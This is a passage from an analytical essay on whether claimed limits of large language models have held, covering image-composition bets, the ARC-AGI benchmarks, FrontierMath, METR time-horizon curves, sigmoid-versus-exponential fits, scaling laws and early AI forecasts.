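The bet was harder to judge than its terms suggest. Alexander declared victory in September 2022 after counting three successes, but staff at Surge AI, a company that supplies human judgements to AI developers, accepted only one. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was orange instead of red. For Imagen 3, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four successes, while Alexander counted three. Forecasters were also too optimistic. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott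 Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), they put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%, but no model won that year.

The terms were also lenient, since a model needed only one good picture in ten for each prompt. If each picture has a 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success in ten is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, and the chance of passing at least three of the five prompts, which was enough to win, is about 77%. Alexander reports that GPT-4o did much better, getting all five prompts right on the first try.

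By then, OpenAI had changed the kind of system it used. DALL-E 2 was a separate diffusion model, whereas GPT-4o generates pictures with the language model itself. That is fairly close to Alexander's guess about a better language model, and far from the human-level AI that Vitor thought necessary.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. Marcus tried a new prompt asking for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Alexander's own harder prompt, which added a newspaper headline to the fox, the raven and the basketball, failed too. Marcus blamed "limitations inherent in LLMs" and predicted that people would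 still easily find such failures in late 2027.

So far, newer systems have kept succeeding where older ones failed, and people have kept finding new failures. In *Image generation*, Marcus retested one of his favourite examples, a horse riding an astronaut, and Google's Imagen 4 got it wrong four times out of four. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who is riding a pelican. Yet in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher could not get the same model to leave off a spider's left front leg, because it removed a different leg instead.

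Alexander and Marcus can both find support in this record, because neither said how complicated a picture a model must get right before it has mastered composition. Testing successive models on prompts that add one object or relation at a time would show whether the models are handling more complexity, and how fast they are improving, which a collection of single failures can't show.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

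François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Its coloured-grid puzzles were the model for the ConceptARC puzzles described earlier. Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should help little. GPT-3 scored 0% on the test in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

Chollet concluded that LLMs were the wrong route to general intelligence. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026). That December, OpenAI's o3, a model with reasoning training, scored 75.7% on Chollet's ARC test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but not on those in the test. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that all intuition about AI capabilities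 would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the format and made the rules harder. o3's score fell to 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers had reached 54%, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro alone. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, judged that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly an engineering problem. Chollet had narrowed his claim. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he said that "large-scale pretraining" had stopped improving true generalisation. Pretraining is the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text. Reasoning training comes later, so the progress of models that had it doesn't contradict him.

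ARC Prize also suspected that models were becoming familiar with the puzzles. The prompt doesn't specify which colour each number in a grid stands for, but Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. It must have seen a lot of ARC material in training, though nobody knows how much this raised its score.

ARC-AGI-3 changed the format in March 2026. The solver plays small games without being told the rules or the goal, and the score compares its action count with that of people playing for the first time. The best LLM at launch scored 0.51%. In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". Less than two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

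| Version | Early LLM score | GPT-6.2 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3% (o3) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.51% (best model at launch) | 100%, or 70.3% with the standard harness |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the 70.3%, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra with the standard harness, so more than a third of its top score depended on the choice of harness.

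The setup therefore caused some of July's failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with its parameters unchanged. The comparison somewhat overstates the harness's benefit, because its designers could study those games and the model got a second try at any it had played badly. It still shows that most of the missing ability was already within GPT-5.6's reach.

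Chollet expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, or sooner if developers aimed at it directly, and was surprised when it took six months, according to posts quoted in intenex's discussion thread. Before Astra's result, Lukas Donkers, who worked on the games, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score would not mean general intelligence had arrived, but that an unsolved benchmark would show it had not. That is a sensible way to use such a test, because it treats a low score as evidence about present systems only.

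### Expert mathematics and freelance work

According to *FrontierMath*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. In July 2025, Epoch launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, with research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5%. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch had revised the problem set between the two results, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision can't plausibly account for such a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so no single advance stands out as the cause.

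In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Human reviewers judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's, and the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even the best agent still falls short on most projects, but anyone who had tested only GPT-6 Astra would have put the limit of current LLMs at about half of what Fable 5.2 achieved.

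### From no discoveries to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2023 Patel asked Dario Amodei why LLMs, which had memorised so much of human knowledge, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Results over the next two years were modest. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes LLMs helping with minor long-standing problems, many of them from Paul Erdős's list. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of those had been solved years earlier and nobody had noticed.

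By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* had called AI's work on the unit distance problem an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research. The problem is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* describes how, in August, an internal version of Astra solved or advanced ten open problems with about $2,000 worth of tokens. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI had also tried it on the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, without success. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how the prime numbers are distributed.

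In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The results also give little support to the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by searching. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of those people had obtained over the past decade.

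These results refute the claim that LLMs cannot discover anything, even if LLMs fail on other problems. But estimating how likely an LLM is to solve the next problem requires counting the failures too. In October, Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, which is an astonishing number of results but a low success rate of about 9%.

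Critics have since asked for new concepts. One commenter in intenex's thread granted that AI had found counterexamples and proved theorems, but knew of no case in which it had introduced a new concept, as mathematicians do when they invent a useful definition. ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4 around a similar "invention gap". Creating concepts may well be harder than proving theorems, but this is a new objection. Patel's question in 2023 was about discoveries.

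### Tasks without an answer key

Scores have not risen on every test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test with newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it.

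With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is consistent with a true rate between about 50% and 70%. The August model may have had no real skill at this, so the later scores don't show that models got worse. But whatever made newer models much better at mathematics did not produce a comparable jump in judging research. Three months is also a short time, given that ARC-AGI-2 scores were still in single figures several months after its launch.

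Sceptics attribute the difference to whether a task is checkable or open-ended. A task is checkable if there is a clear and fairly easy way to establish that an answer is right, as when a program verifies a proof. It is open-ended if success depends on judgement, or on consequences that appear only much later. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, so it needs some way to recognise them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. ARC Prize had similarly written in 2025 that AI could reliably automate tasks if the model knew the subject and something could verify the result.

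Kruer's *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* responds to OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Kruer argues that a theorem is the best possible case for an AI agent, because the statement says exactly what counts as success and mathematicians have examined it for decades. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more work than doing the job. Kruer's example is chip design, where a typical project is said to employ about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. Without a specification, people have to review the output themselves, and they can't keep up with how much LLMs produce.

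This argument is better than most of those about design because it explains the successes as well as the failures, including why results on TASTE and FrontierMath diverged. It fits the Remote Labor Index less well. No program can determine whether an animation would satisfy a client, yet success on the index's projects rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Kruer could reply that a reviewer can at least compare a finished animation with the brief, whereas a research proposal may take years to prove its worth. That is plausible, but the argument then covers less than "most knowledge work". Kruer's point about the effort of checking holds up better, since someone still has to identify the 59% of projects that an agent with a 41% success rate fails.

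### What a run of fallen limits supports

The tasks in this record are not a fair sample of everything people have said AI can't do. Test designers need problems with definite answers, and they prefer ones that might show progress within a few years. Chollet's team deliberately looks for tasks that people find easy and current models fail, so the first scores are bound to be low. Once a test is famous, developers work on it. People are also more likely to remember the limits that were overcome, because those are the ones that get celebrated in writing.

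*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argued that impressive trends depended on which tasks researchers chose to measure, and that a chart of GPT models on ARC-AGI-2 would "mostly just be a flat line". The general point about task selection was sound, but the scores did not stay flat, and the early results near zero turned out to be poor evidence of how later models would perform.

What a later success shows also depends on what had to change to achieve it. In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin wrote that "GPTs will NEVER solve the A::B problem", a puzzle about rewriting strings of symbols, and offered $10,000 to anyone who proved him wrong. *What can LLMs never do?* recounts that someone claimed the money within a day, which left no time to build a better model, but a better prompt was enough. GPT-5.6 needed a new harness for ARC-AGI-3, and the image bet took three years and a different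 kind of image generator. The image bet is therefore the weakest evidence that existing models could already do a task if people asked properly, but it counts as much as the other cases as evidence of what the field will eventually achieve.

The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*) to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an openly available LLM and four modest graphics processors. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training rather than a single breakthrough. A critic could have correctly listed everything the 2025 systems lacked and still been wrong about how hard it would be to add.

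Both sides also change what counts as success. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" without defining it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Huang for this and Marcus for moving from a published definition of AGI to a list of ten requirements, some closer to superintelligence. Alexander's bet avoided most of this problem because its terms fixed the prompts and the date in advance, though people still argued about the colour of a basketball.

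There is good reason to expect the next limit to fall if, as with earlier ones, people can do the task, success is easy to recognise, and developers want to achieve it. There is much less reason to expect this for tasks like judging research, where there have been few attempts and little progress. The record also weakens some arguments for expecting a limit. Vitor thought that combining objects correctly required a world model that such systems lacked, and people have said much the same about unfamiliar games. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote out the mechanics of each game as logical rules and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Anyone who now argues that LLMs will fail at some other task because they lack a world model needs to explain why that didn't stop them in these cases.

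## Whether growth curves reveal a ceiling

Plotting some measure of ability against release date for successive generations of models produces a curve. The early part of an exponential or an S-curve, the two shapes people argue about most, contains very little information about where the curve ends. Yet optimists, who extend the curve, and sceptics, who look for signs that it is bending, both use the early part to predict where it ends.

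### An S-curve in its early years

An exponential keeps doubling at regular intervals. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that begins the same way, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, $K$. Let $h(t)$ be the level at time $t$, $r$ the early growth rate, and $t_0$ the time when the curve reaches half its ceiling. The sigmoid and the exponential that matches its beginning are

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}, \qquad E(t) = K e^{r(t-t_0)}.$$

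Dividing the first by the second gives $h/E = 1 - h/K$. The sigmoid therefore falls short of the exponential by the fraction

$$\frac{E-h}{E} = \frac{h}{K}.$$

A technology at 2% of its ceiling is 2% below the exponential. Suppose the level is now 2 hours (the next part explains the unit) and early growth doubles it every 207 days.

| Ceiling | Shortfall at 2 hours | Time until the curve reaches half its ceiling |
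|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 2% | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 hours | 0.2% | 5.1 years |
| 10,000 hours | 0.02% | 7.0 years |

These ceilings differ by a factor of 100, but at 2 hours the shortfalls differ by less than two percentage points. No existing measurement is nearly that precise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, put OpenAI's o3 at 121 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 201 minutes.

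At half the ceiling, the sigmoid is one doubling behind the exponential, or about seven months with these numbers. Even that gap is easy to miss, because a delayed product launch could cause the same one. At 90% of the ceiling, the sigmoid is more than three doublings behind, or nearly two years, and the gap is obvious without statistics.

### METR's time horizon

The hours in the table are METR's unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The easiest tasks take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the hardest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Each model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted its results to

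$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half. The model's time horizon, $h$, is thus the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. It measures difficulty, and the model itself usually finishes much faster than a person.

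GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, while in 2025, o3 reached about 110 minutes on the original tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Their paper doesn't treat the good fit as evidence against a ceiling. In an appendix, they explain that the first part of a curve that levels off looks very much like an exponential, and that without signs of slowing "it is essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that when a sigmoid is fitted to the early part alone, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. METR also cites the lack of any slowdown as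 a reason to prefer the exponential, but a curve with a distant ceiling wouldn't have slowed visibly yet either.

The growth rate is much easier to measure than a ceiling. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which is another possible source of bias. METR's data can therefore be used to estimate how fast horizons have grown, but not where they will stop.

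### A ceiling of about three hours

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. They put the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

A sigmoid reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. Among the models used in the fit, those on either side of the inflection date were o3, with a time horizon of 94 minutes in METR's original series, and Grok 4, with 109. The fit therefore implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

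The result depends heavily on how the fit's error is measured. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve puts GPT-2 at 4 seconds instead of 2, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 150 minutes instead of 173. In minutes, the squared errors are about 0.001 and 529, so the error for GPT-2 hardly matters. In natural logarithms, they are about 0.48 and 0.02, so it matters far more. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the models of 2025, whose horizons happened to rise in a fairly straight line, as the middle of a sigmoid does.

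Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty is proportional to the estimate. METR's original interval for GPT-5 ran from about half to twice the estimate, so a miss of 23 minutes at that level means very little. Giving recent models extra weight still makes some sense, since a straight line through six years of logarithms could hide a bend in the last few months. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, since they tuned their curve to the measure on which they then scored both.

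Their other model is more interesting. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the base model, and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning training, which is zero for models without it. Both $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their sizes. Suppose the base model levels off at a horizon of 10 minutes while reasoning training multiplies it by 2, then 4, then 8. The combined horizon keeps doubling even though the base model has stopped improving. Ge and colleagues estimated that the inflection point was November 2024 for the base model and would be June 2026 for reasoning. Their combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens.

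They also proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing until the last one passes its inflection. In the simplified version used for the proof, each technology that levels off lowers the overall growth rate, so doubling times can only get longer. But METR's doubling times have become shorter. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. The version fitted to the data can produce such a speed-up, because the bracket starts at 1 and grows when reasoning training arrives.

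On this view, an exponential lasts as long as new techniques keep arriving. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another will arrive. They also call continued exponential growth plausible, and write that it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone". They are right, and the point applies to their date in June 2025 as much as to METR's extrapolation.

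### What the next models did

When the paper appeared, METR had already published an estimate above the three-hour ceiling. It had estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model was not among the 15 in the paper. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the test has few tasks of that length and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them.

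Part of the jump came from METR's revision of its task collection, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. Raising the implied ceiling by the same proportion would put it at just over five hours, still slightly below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. The simple sigmoid failed within months, since Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026.

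The model with two sigmoids is harder to judge, because its plateau begins just where METR's test stops working. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded collection of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that scores are almost too close to the maximum to tell models apart. Any score capped at 100% must eventually flatten, so if METR had kept only its original tasks, it would soon have seen a plateau no matter what the models could do.

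In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. This continued growth is evidence against a general plateau starting in mid-2026, although a few months is a short time to see one.

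There is also some evidence that base models had not levelled off by late 2024. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer without a chain of thought on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. That is much slower than growth with reasoning, but it isn't a plateau. The comparison is indirect, because the tasks differ from METR's and later training may help a model even when it has to answer at once.

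The horizon can double steadily without ability growing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found little difference between those that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth between them may come from measuring ability by task length.

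Growth curves differ between kinds of task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's had grown much more slowly between June and October. This is a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. The slower growth is harder to interpret, because employees may hand over harder tasks as their agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon.

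### Two explanations for a speed-up

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

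A speed-up is as hard to extrapolate as a plateau. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Since each company had sped up once, nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, arriving a year later.

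dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the points well. If AI is speeding up AI research, growth could accelerate further. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training, growth should continue at the new rate until that technique runs out. Both explanations fit progress so far, and both are compatible with a ceiling somewhere above present models.

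### Scaling laws and the loss that stays

Scaling laws leave dates out and relate a model's loss to what went into training it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and summarised the results as

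$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. The last two terms shrink as models and datasets grow. The 1.69 stays, and researchers call it the irreducible loss.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes about 100 times as much computation and halves the two shrinking terms, but the total only falls to 1.81.

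The irreducible loss is a ceiling on prediction, because text is partly unpredictable. After "My sister's name is", even a perfect predictor can only assign probabilities to the common names. Because this ceiling applies however intelligent the predictor is, it doesn't show how well a model could prove theorems or write software.

Its value is also an extrapolation and has the same problem as the ceiling of a sigmoid. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the formula to data they had read off one of Hoffmann's charts and got 1.82 instead of 1.69. With that value, the 1.81 in the example would be impossible.

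A model's abilities can't be read directly off its loss. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a large improvement on the few that decide whether a proof works may barely change it. Small improvements can also have large effects. LeCun's formula for compounding errors illustrates this, though real LLMs don't follow it closely. Under the formula, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% that length rises to about 138 steps, and at 99.75% to about 277. On a chart, accuracy would seem to be levelling off even though task length kept doubling.

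Loss also measures only the raw model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems or write code, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Loss and ability have improved at very different rates in OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. During the slow period, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models rose about sixtyfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 for GPT-5. During the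 fast period, two broad indices of ability stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which loss doesn't capture.

### The "scaling wall"

The argument over whether scaling will hit a wall goes back at least to March 2022, when Marcus questioned scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. It revived in late 2024. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines declaring scaling dead, after reports that companies were getting too little from ever larger pretraining runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to a new age of discovery. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded to the general mood by saying "there is no wall".

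GPT-4.5 seemed to prove the sceptics right when it came out in February 2025. It was much larger than its predecessors, but many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

But scaling laws had not predicted a dramatic improvement. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, each whole number in OpenAI's GPT series conventionally meant a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a number meant about tenfold. By Hoffmann's formula, ten times the computation cuts the reducible part of the loss by only about 30%. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* adds that people compared GPT-4.5 with the many improved models released since GPT-4, which hid the gain from pretraining alone. The disappointment with GPT-4.5 was good evidence that a larger pretraining run had become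 a poor way to spend money in early 2025, but weak evidence that the scaling law had failed.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI then used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because the company could improve its models faster by expanding the later stages of training. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5.

In July 2025 Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argued on theoretical grounds that LLMs face a wall, because the exponents in their scaling laws are so small that making the models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". In OpenAI's 2020 measurements, for example, loss fell roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power $-0.05$. At that rate, halving the loss would take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computation. Coveney and Succi also argued that the process that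 lets LLMs learn so much may itself cause errors to accumulate, and that larger datasets contain more spurious correlations.

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the whole loss as error. In Hoffmann's formula, which separates out the irreducible part, halving the rest takes about 100 times the computation, not a million. The argument also holds only if reliability has to come from scale. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten and a program can check its answers, 50 independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time. That is why small exponents did not prevent the run of computer-checked proofs in 2026. Where no such check exists, Coveney and Succi's worry about reliability still applies. In METR's 2025 data, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were only about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time.

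The drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 casts doubt on the idea that even pretraining had reached a wall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the drop came because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, sceptics were right about a stall, but the cause was engineering trouble at one company. The loss was measured only on OpenAI's own code, so the figures can't show that pretraining improved equally for every kind of text.

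### Running out of inputs

A curve of ability over time depends on how fast developers add inputs and how much each addition helps. It can flatten because developers can't get more chips, electricity or text, even though more would still help, or because more inputs no longer help. Only the second is a limit of the method, and plotting ability against inputs, as scaling-law studies do, is a better way to find it.

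Some inputs to AI training can't keep growing at their present rate. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train leading models doubles every six to ten months. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by between 64 and about 1,000, and they doubt that enough capacity will exist for many more such increases. A shortage of power stations could therefore slow progress without revealing anything about what a larger model could do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would also use up the stock of public human writing some time between 2026 and 2032. That would limit training on such text, but it wouldn't show how much a better method could learn from it.

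Reasoning training has a limit of this kind too. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on why horizons had begun to grow tenfold a year, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company that uses 1% of its computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by raising the share to 50%. After that, it can add little more without increasing its total computation. The resulting slowdown would look like the top of a sigmoid, but its cause would be the size of the budget.

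Developers can also substitute one input for another. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed the most to recent growth in ability. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best available, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of computation will hold back AI research. Davidson still considers a shortage plausible later, and notes that some new algorithms may prove useful only in larger models.

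An economic limit can be permanent in practice, because a technique that needed more money than the world could spare would never produce the result, even if its method could in principle. But whether such a limit exists depends on prices, budgets and rival uses of electricity, which a curve of test scores doesn't measure. Flat scores would be better evidence of a limit in the method if several companies had increased computation, data and research effort, and the test still left plenty of room for improvement. The tests of judgement that METR added in November are a reasonable place to look for this. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, but the test is too new to have a curve.

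## How past verdicts and forecasts about AI turned out

People have made confident predictions about AI since the 1950s, and many are now old enough to check. Some early critics described the methods of their day accurately but wrongly extended their verdict to every possible machine. Early enthusiasts' mistakes were mostly about dates.

### Dreyfus and the horse race

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Most AI researchers were then working on symbolic AI and expected a great deal from it. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Dreyfus saw quick successes on simple problems, followed by stagnation on harder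 ones. He later compared the researchers to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon, a comparison similar to Carlini's with towers.

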